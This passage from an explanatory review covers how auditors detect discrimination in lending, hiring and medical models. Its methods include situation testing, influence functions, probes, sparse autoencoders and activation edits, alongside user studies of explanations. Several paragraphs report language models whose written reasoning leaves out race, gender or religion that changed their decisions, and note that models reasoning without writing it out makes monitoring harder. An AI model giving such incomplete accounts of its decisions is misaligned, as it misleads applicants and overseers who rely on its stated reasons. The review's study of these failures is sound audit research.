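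The method calculates the difference in refusal rates, Δp = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the rate among the women and p₀ the rate among the men. It then checks whether chance could explain the difference by calculating a lower limit:

Δp − z × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / k].

For a 95% one-sided limit, z is 1.645. If the bank refuses 12 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, Δp is 0.6 and the lower limit is about 0.36. Since this is above zero, the result is statistically significant.

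In experiments on artificial and real data, the method found more cases than ordinary situation testing. It found some even when the model was counterfactually fair. This can happen near the threshold, where the bank might refuse both the woman and her male counterpart but approve most of the men similar to him. Alvarez and Ruggieri also found that testing sex and race separately missed discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two.

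The extra cases are only as reliable as the causal model. Goethals and colleagues object that counterfactual fairness rests on assumptions that nobody can test and that the true causal relations are usually unknown. They add that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link with the protected attribute, so the method could miss unlawful discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no one can be certain of having the right causal model. They see the model as a way for experts and the people affected to set out an agreed view of the problem. This opens the assumptions to criticism, but agreement does not make them true. An auditor can at least repeat the test with several plausible models and report whether the result changes.

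Another objection is that one cannot vary race alone. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that comparing people who are identical except for race ignores how race shapes the rest of their lives. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that a causal model allows for this by also changing salary, district and anything else that race affects.

Their reply works if race is a cause and those characteristics are its effects. It is less convincing if living in certain places and being treated in certain ways are part of what it means to belong to a race, because then there is no separate cause to change. The simple switching test largely avoids this problem because an auditor can always change an entry in a record. The result shows how the model uses that entry, but not what the person's life would have been like as a member of another race.

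### Tracing a decision to past cases

None of these comparisons shows why the model learned to penalise a district. To find out, an auditor can look for the training examples that most influenced a decision. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes.

Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's risk as the share of past borrowers in the same district who defaulted, and refuses anyone with a risk above 50%. In the loan records used earlier to illustrate Rashomon sets, 285 of the 500 borrowers in district 1 defaulted, so the estimate there is 57%. Removing one defaulter in district 1 lowers it by about 0.09 percentage points, removing someone there who repaid raises it by about 0.11, and removing a borrower in district 0 doesn't change it.

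Retraining a large model for every past case would take too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the change without retraining:

change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here n is the number of training cases. ∇L(z) is how the error on past case z changes as the model's parameters change, and ∇f(x) is the same for the prediction about applicant x. H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained model. In the district example, with squared error, the formula reduces to (0.57 − outcome) / 500, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. This gives the same two figures as retraining. For neural networks the approximation can be much worse, because the error does not curve so simply.

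No single borrower's record changes the estimate much, so the auditor has to add up influences by group. Members of group 1 account for 240 of the 285 defaults in district 1. Without group 1's records, the estimate would fall to 45% and the lender would approve applicants from the district. A member of group 0 who lives there is therefore refused because of other people's defaults, most by members of group 1.

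This kind of tracing is most useful when the records may be wrong. If a clerk had recorded 100 late payments by members of group 1 as defaults, correcting those records would lower the estimate to 37%. Switching group or district would not reveal the mistake. Influence scores could direct the auditor to the district's default records, but the auditor would have to check them against the original payments to find out which were false.

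## Can looking inside a neural network reveal discrimination?

Switching an applicant's group is easy when group is an entry in a table, but a language model that reads CVs has no such entry. It can infer sex from a first name or pronoun, and ethnicity from a surname, college or writing style. An image model can infer both from a face. Occlusion and gradient scores show which words or pixels affected the output, but not what the model inferred from them. Some researchers therefore study a network's internal values, the numbers it calculates between input and output.

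### Editing the text of a CV

An auditor can still learn a lot without looking inside the model, by editing the text it is given. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview the people described in real CVs, and changed the names to signal a different race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt was short, the four open models they tested, which anyone can download, invited Black and white candidates at nearly the same rate.

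The researchers then added the name and location of a real employer and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rate grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company that tested its screening model with a simple prompt could miss a bias that appears in use.

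All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and similar but smaller gaps favoured women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause, made little difference.

Removing names from CVs would not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers used anonymous CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. But the colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach, so this test alone can't establish that the models were responding to race.

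### Reasons that leave out the bias

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

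Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such cases automatically in hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model first read 30 applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decision. For each characteristic, a program wrote two versions of many applications, one that emphasised it and one that removed or reversed it. If n₁ applications succeeded only in the first version and n₂ only in the second, the effect among n applications was

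Δ = (n₁ − n₂) / n.

The researchers kept an effect if chance was unlikely to explain it. They called the bias unverbalized if the model gave the characteristic as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed one such bias on religion, approving loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion instead of a majority one. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 92 loans. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with religion. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it refused one applicant because of their debt-to-income ratio but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other, so someone who read only the refusal would have found a sensible financial reason.

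Of the seven models tested, five had an unverbalized gender bias in hiring and five had a racial one. Most of these biases were between 3 and 5 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority. Other effects involved possible proxies. For example, Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 points higher when the application suggested good English, which could disadvantage immigrants. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain, since a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The method can find only characteristics that the first language model proposes.

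Reasoning that does mention race is hard to interpret too. One racial characteristic came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's answers sometimes included a person's background but described it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these disclaimers as mentions, so a disclaimer could lead their search to discard a real effect. A model's reasoning is therefore not good evidence that race made no difference, whether it leaves race out or includes a denial that race mattered.

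Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Screening a CV is a fairly easy task, so a model may not need to write down the considerations behind its decision.

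### What a probe measures

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of internal values. To build a probe, an auditor runs the network on data from people whose group is known and records the values at one layer. The auditor then trains a small classifier to predict each person's group from those values and tests it on other people.

Suppose the lender builds Model B, 3I − 2Z, as a network whose middle layer holds income and district. The best probe predicts group 1 for everyone in district 1 and group 0 for everyone else. It correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 applicants, or 80%, although group is never an input.

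A second lender's network holds the same two values in its middle layer but does not use district after that, so its score is 3I. A probe on that layer is also right 80% of the time. Only the first lender refuses people because of where they live, and the probe results do not show which lender that is. A probe measures whether a layer contains information about group, which the decision may or may not use.

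Language models contain much information about sex and ethnicity for ordinary reasons, such as choosing between "he" and "she", so finding it with a probe is weak evidence of discrimination. Failing to find it does not prove that the model is fair, because the probe's simple classifier may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

### Changing the internal values

To find out what the decision uses, an auditor can overwrite an internal value, let the network finish its calculation and compare the outputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of such an intervention as

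IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x).

Here x is the input, m is the output of interest, a is an internal value and a′ is its replacement, often taken from a run on a different input. "Do" means replacing a with a′ and running the rest of the network as usual.

For a high-income applicant from district 1, changing the stored district from 1 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 3 in the first lender's network but leaves it at 3 in the second lender's. The intervention reveals a difference between the networks that the probe could not detect.

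To show that district is a proxy, the auditor still needs the probe or other evidence that district carries information about group, because the intervention does not show this.

To find a concept such as "female" in a large network, researchers look for a direction, which is a combination of many internal values that changes with the concept. They do this because a concept rarely has a single value of its own. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed one way to find this direction, the concept activation vector. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe how to calculate the vector for a language model. They train a classifier to distinguish the internal values for sentences about a concept from those for random sentences. The classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, form the vector.

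Kim's test then measures how fast the output changes as the internal values move along the vector. In the first lender's network, the vector for group 1 points entirely along district, because income is unrelated to group. The score falls by 2 for each unit of movement along the vector. In the second lender's network, the vector is the same, but moving along it does not change the score.

Gao and colleagues try to measure bias from the vectors alone, without looking at decisions. They turn each concept into a refined vector C and calculate

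bias score = | cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female) |,

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A high score means that the network places "doctor" closer to one sex than to the other.

Their results show how risky it is to audit a model without checking its outputs. For Gemma 2 9B, the score's rank correlations with four output-based measures ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. For Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from −0.94 to 1.00, so an auditor who relied on the score could have ranked that model's biases in almost the reverse of the order given by one of the measures. The figures are consistent with rankings of only six items, which would make such wide variation more likely.

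### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used directions to change decisions. At each layer, they averaged the internal values for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction u. They then replaced every list of internal values v with

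v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u.

⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction, and b is the point halfway between the two groups' averages. The edit sets everyone's position along the direction to b and leaves all other directions unchanged.

In the first lender's network, the average district value is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so the halfway point is 0.5. The edit sets everyone's district value to 0.5, and the score becomes 3I − 1, the same score that Grabowicz and colleagues' method produced by averaging group out of Model A. This removes the approval gap, but it also removes any information that district could have provided about the risk of default.

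The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates in the hiring models to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The researchers calculated the directions from short artificial texts, which were quite different from the real CVs they tested the edit on. Most of the models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit that removed the directions left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

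The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from explicit signals of race such as names. Karvonen and Marks regard this as their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race and not just responding to prestige. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a successful edit can't show whether a network used group itself or something closely related to it. In the lending example, the edit turns Model A (3I − 2G) into 3I − 1 as well.

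Other edits have transferred less well. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) cut bias by about half in two smaller language models by removing information about race, but that the edit worked poorly on prompts with a different format. Any such edit requires access to the network's internal workings, as does calculating gradients.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

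To use a probe or a concept activation vector, an auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. It rewrites a list of internal values x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training keeps ε small while penalising activity, so only a few of the thousands of features are active at once. People, or another language model, then read texts that activate a feature and try to label it.

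Such a list describes what a network contains. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels, mostly from the nineteenth century, and compared its features with 11 themes, such as marriage and class. Of 523 selective features, 74 matched references to men more closely than they matched any other theme. We can learn something about the novels from this, but the model makes no decisions that could discriminate.

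Marks and colleagues combined a sparse autoencoder with interventions to find the features behind a decision. They used Bias in Bios, a 2019 collection of professional biographies in which the task is to identify a person's occupation. They trained a classifier, based on the very small language model Pythia-70M, on biographies of only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore get every training example right from gender alone.

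The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. After reading texts that activated these features, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to occupation, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Prediction matches gender | Correct occupation, worst group |
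|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. After the removal, its predictions matched gender only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. With retraining, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses to correct it. Removing neurons, the network's individual internal values, worked much worse than removing features, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. They needed that data because almost no neurons had a clear meaning.

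This is one of the clearest successes for sparse autoencoders, but the conditions were favourable. The network was tiny, and gender was the only planned distraction and an extreme one. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's internal values unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the features behind a classifier for the same task and found that some of the unexplained variation affected the output. Nobody can label that part, so an auditor can't rule out that it carries information about gender.

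### Racial bias in medical models

Hospital notes are a harder test. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They ran notes about Black and white patients through each model and a sparse autoencoder, then trained a probe to predict race from the autoencoder's features. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but the most predictive feature alone had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

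That feature was active on phrases such as "African American", as expected, but also on mentions of cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and fights with the police. This revealed an association that the researchers had not specified in advance.

To test whether the feature could affect an answer, they then gave the models summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Artificially increasing the feature's activity raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor.

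The 51 and 80 points measure the effect of forcing the feature up, not how differently the models treat real patients. The researchers also chose the strength of the increase partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, which favours large effects. The contrast with the features for white patients is more informative than the size of either number.

Removing the feature worked fairly well on a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

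The result was different on more realistic tasks. The researchers inserted a patient's race into an otherwise unchanged case and asked the model, for example, whether the notes suggested a particular condition. Race changed the answers in all five tests. The largest effect was for uterine fibroids, where describing the patient as Black increased the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by 0.51 on average (multiplying the odds by about 1.7). Removing all the features they had linked to race reduced this increase in log-odds by only 0.05. It reduced the effect by 0.03 in one other test and made no difference in the remaining three.

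An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the effect in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Karvonen and Marks found such instructions unreliable for hiring, so neither method works in every case. Karvonen and Marks's edit changed whole directions at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features, mostly at one layer. This may partly explain the different results, but the models and tasks also differed.

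Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic cases the models spread information about race across many medical features. An auditor would then have to decide whether a feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy, for example, was acting as a proxy for race, and removing it could harm the diagnosis. This is the same problem as with district in Model B, except that the proxy is inside the network.

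Labels can also fail to transfer from one kind of text to another. An online catalogue described one feature of the smaller model as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the hospital notes the feature was active on mentions of heart valve replacements. An auditor who trusted the catalogue might wrongly dismiss or suspect a feature.

### When are sparse autoencoders worth using?

Simpler methods often do better than sparse autoencoders when an auditor already knows what to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did no better than those that used the network's internal values directly,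 probably because the features are an imperfect copy of those values and so can't contain more information.

In the second comparison, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Prompting and further training were also better at making a model write about a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards methods that solve specific problems.

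Peng and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to test. An auditor can train a probe to check whether a hiring model contains information about race, but may not know that the model also rewards a formal tone or membership of a particular club. A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate features, and the auditor then selects those that predict the decisions.

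Errors matter less in this use because the auditor can check each candidate without the autoencoder. If a feature seems to represent a formal tone, the auditor can rewrite applications in a different tone and see whether the decisions change. A wrong label would then do little more than waste some time. But an unreliable feature directly harms an attempt to detect or remove a known concept.

A language model can also suggest candidates without access to internal values, as one did for Arcuschin and colleagues. Peng and colleagues report that, on texts such as news headlines, a sparse autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than a prompted language model. The comparison gives auditors a reason to try both methods, though headlines are very different from loan decisions.

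A search that finds nothing suspicious is much less informative. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) note in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that one autoencoder captures only some of a network's features, and that retraining it from a different random start can produce different ones. Combining several autoencoders improved their results, including on a task that involved removing misleading associations. An auditor who finds no feature for ethnicity may have missed one that another autoencoder would have captured.

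### Translating internal values into text

Newer tools describe internal values in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal values into a written description, and the second reconstructs the values from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contained more information about the values.

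These descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the context. For a CV screener, they might show that the model had inferred that an anonymous candidate was a woman, which a list of important words would not show directly. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

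Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less, which makes tools that directly inspect their internal values more urgent.

A translation has the same limitation as a probe when used to detect discrimination. If it mentions the candidate's sex, that suggests the network contains this information, but not that the information affected the decision. The auditor still has to change the internal values, or the words in the CV that led to the inference, and see whether the interview decision changes.

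## Do people notice discrimination when shown an explanation?

The people who read the scores, counterfactuals and charts that explanation methods produce are often loan officers, judges or caseworkers with a few minutes for each case. Several experiments have tested how people interpret these explanations, mostly with paid participants recruited online.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Suppose Model B recommends refusing a high-income applicant, and a chart shows the loan officer that living in district 1 took two points off the score. A study could measure whether the officer judges the system unfair. It could also measure whether the officer realises that the district 1 penalty is discriminatory because it falls mostly on group 1, or whether the officer makes fairer decisions, for example by approving more high-income people from that district.

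None of these guarantees the others. An officer who dislikes all automated decisions will call Model B unfair without noticing the district penalty. Another may understand the penalty and still follow the recommendation because they think district predicts risk well. A third could narrow the gap by approving extra members of group 1 at random, without understanding the model.

### Four styles of explanation

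Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied the first outcome. They asked 160 American crowd workers to judge predictions of reoffending from a logistic regression, which they had trained on the COMPAS data with race as an input. Each participant saw six defendants and one style of explanation:

- **Input influence:** the model's own weights, as rows of plus and minus signs beside every possible value of each input.
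- **Demographic:** the share of past defendants in each category who reoffended, such as 40% of white and 55% of African-American defendants.
- **Sensitivity:** the changes to this defendant's data that would reverse the prediction, which is a counterfactual explanation.
- **Case-based:** what happened to past defendants with the same data, such as six out of ten reoffending.

Some participants judged a model trained on the raw data, and the others judged one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. For two of the six defendants each participant saw, changing the defendant's race would reverse the model's prediction.

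Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. They rated the raw model lower than the adjusted one (p = 0.03), and rated predictions that depended on race much lower than those that didn't (p < 0.001). The gap between race-dependent and other predictions was larger with sensitivity explanations than with input influence (p = 0.02), because a sensitivity explanation shows that this defendant would have had a different prediction if white. Input influence shows the same plus sign beside "African-American" for every defendant.

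A participant's fairness rating does not prove whether they noticed the role of race. The predictions that depended on race were all close calls, with an average confidence of 52% in the raw model. A participant who learned that only six of ten similar people had reoffended could have given a low rating because the evidence was weak. About a third of the participants considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair. Some of them may have noticed the role of race and still given a high rating because they did not object to it.

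### Gendered words and job-related words

The same recommendations can look fair or unfair depending on which words an explanation highlights. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Each participant read 14 biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

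The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". They then chose 14 biographies on which both models made the same recommendation. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors classed as teachers and three male teachers classed as professors. One group of participants saw job-related words highlighted with LIME, another saw gendered words, and a third saw no explanation.

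Participants gave the system an average fairness rating of 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the explanations showed job-related words, and 2.54 when they showed gendered words. They also rejected more recommendations when they saw gendered words. But neither kind of explanation significantly changed how accurately they told right recommendations from wrong ones. Their accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words.

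The explanations did change how errors were divided between women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed 41.3% of female professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights reduced the gap to 9.7 points, making decisions fairer by this measure. People who distrusted the system switched more women from teacher to professor and more men from professor to teacher, whether or not the AI's recommendation was right. Job-related highlights widened the gap, partly because participants corrected fewer cases in which the AI had called a male teacher a professor.

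This is a problem for using fairness ratings to detect discrimination. The job-related model made the same stereotyped errors as the gendered one, but nothing in its explanations looked suspicious.

### When the bias runs through a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared direct use of a protected attribute with use of a proxy. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a logistic regression. The researchers added an invented gender to each real loan record. In the proxy version, they replaced gender with a university, which for some women was a women's college. The recommendations favoured 60% of the men and 40% of the women, an approval ratio of 0.67.

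Each participant judged ten applicants in each of two rounds. Some saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model's approval ratio was below 0.8. Some participants in the proxy version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women.

The table shows some of the effects. Fairness ratings ran from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

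| Change | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness as a reason to disagree | Approval of women | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use: add explanations | −0.89 | +33 points | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Proxy: add explanations | +0.11* | −3 points* | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Proxy, with explanations: disclose the low ratio | −0.43 | +3 points* | +7 points | +0.10 |
| Proxy, with explanations: disclose the ratio and the link between college and gender | −0.66 | +22 points | +10 points | +0.16 |

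Explanations made participants much more likely to recognise unfairness when the chart included gender, but made no significant difference when it included university instead. In both versions, explanations led participants to approve fewer women. This is more surprising in the gender version, where the same charts that made the system look unfair also made participants follow its bias more closely.

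The participants' written reasons suggest why. Many who saw the charts said they were trying to ignore gender, but others adopted the model's assessment as their own. Some who saw a negative bar beside a women's college concluded that the college was not good. One participant who knew about the bias wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Telling people about the correlation helped them recognise the proxy bias, and with explanations it was followed by fairer decisions. Without explanations, the same information lowered fairness ratings by 0.42 but did not significantly change the approval ratio. The improvement with explanations mostly reversed harm that the explanations had caused. Goyal and colleagues found that the approval ratio was only 0.03 higher with both explanations and full disclosure than with neither, which was not a significant difference.

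Some of the change after disclosure may have come from a survey after the first round, which asked all participants whether the system was fair across genders and could have made them more careful in the second. No group judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure for comparison. The researchers also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI, even if the participant chose it because they suspected bias against a woman.

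In this experiment, accuracy was a poor measure of whether participants noticed discrimination. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points in the direct version and 2 in the proxy version. But because the researchers had built the data so that women were less likely to repay, a participant who followed the gender bias would tend to score better.

### Can people identify the criterion?

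A fairness rating does not show which inputs a participant thinks the model uses. Goyal and colleagues asked participants which inputs might have caused bias, but did not report the answers. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this more directly. Its model predicted that all Black male law graduates would fail the bar exam and all others would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

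The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other data, and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it helped reveal the rule. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

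The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. It also reported more trust in the model than the first group did. When asked whether they agreed that the model was fair across races, the group with the least information averaged 3.9 out of 7, and the others each averaged 4.8. Ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups.

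No participant fully identified the rule, and only three were partly right, for example by naming race together with family income. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised some concern about race or gender, more than in the other groups. They noticed a problem but did not work out what it was. The experiment shows that an explanation can mislead people without containing a false statement. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out importance scores, so the experiment does not show that those scores would have failed.

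In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced a neural network. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between face-recognition models. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of artificial faces. In the training data for one biased model, dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and in the data for another, light-skinned faces appeared only from the front.

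Participants preferred the fair model to the first biased model in 52.8% of comparisons, which is close to chance. When the fair model was compared with the second biased model, they chose the biased one 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). That p-value may overstate the evidence, because a binomial test treats choices as independent and each person made many. Still, there was no sign that the maps helped. Each map shows which parts of one picture the network relied on, but the bias came from the selection of pictures used to train it.

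Walter (2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, describes more encouraging evidence. In an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify its bias. This suggests that an explanation can help people notice bias when it brings out the relevant fact.

### Do explanations lead to fairer decisions?

An explanation can also include a measure of the AI's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people a parole task. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and charts showing how biased the AI was against each ethnic group and how much each input contributed. The researchers generated the bias figures at random and balanced the recommendations, so that neither favoured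 any group.

They measured fairness by calculating each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates and taking the size of the difference. The average gap fell steadily:

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

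The last row assumes that participants have no bias and an independent 60% chance of getting each case right, which is about how accurate they were. With only four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points, so even an unbiased person will usually appear biased. Larger samples shrink the gap even if bias stays the same. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant distortion from the unequal numbers, but chance alone would produce a fall of about 13 points, most of the 15.5 observed. The gap between male and female candidates also fell, from 24.5 points to 11.0, although the charts did not mention sex. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

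By contrast, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) found that explanations made people's decisions less fair across racial groups when they bid in a rental housing market with AI advice. A more biased AI also made their decisions less fair. When participants went back to deciding alone, their decisions no longer showed significant racial unfairness.

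Greater confidence may be part of the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values against no explanation, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Explanations raised confidence, but no version improved performance. The study did not test discrimination, but it suggests that experienced professionals can also become falsely confident.

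Professionals can also follow a discriminatory system's advice. In an experiment described by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness.

### Would a readable model work better?

Rudin expects people to debate bias more easily when they can read the model. None of these experiments tests that directly, because none compares people shown a readable model with people shown a black box and an explanation.

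The input-influence explanations in the study by Dodge and colleagues came closest to showing people a readable model, because they displayed a logistic regression's own weights in simplified form. They were worse than sensitivity explanations at exposing individual predictions that depended on race. A reader would have had to add up the weights for each defendant to find out whether race had changed the prediction. This suggests that even a readable model may need a counterfactual explanation, at least for someone judging a single case.

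The proxy experiment is a more serious challenge to the case for simple models. Goyal and colleagues calculated their bar charts from the weights of a logistic regression, so the bars accurately showed how much each displayed input had contributed. Rudin's objection that explanations are unfaithful therefore does not apply to these charts. Yet the charts alone did not make participants rate the model as less fair. Their ratings fell once the researchers disclosed the low approval ratio, but they cited unfairness as a reason to disagree significantly more often only if they also learned which colleges women attended. A readable model would have shown them the same weight on university without giving them that information.

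Readability probably helps more with direct use. Few participants in the bar-exam study identified the rule that failed every Black man, but more would very likely have done so if they had seen it. However, the study did not show it to them, and a real model would contain other rules that might distract from it. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), among studies in which explanations made people worse at deciding when to rely on a model.

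A proper test would show one group a readable model and the other post-hoc explanations of a model with similar accuracy and the same discriminatory criterion. It would ask participants to name the criterion and then measure their decisions. One version would use the protected attribute as the criterion, and another would use a proxy. Without such a test, it is only a reasonable expectation that ordinary users will find discrimination more often in a readable model. This expectation has better support when the model uses the protected attribute directly than when it uses a proxy.

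## What can an explanation prove under discrimination law?

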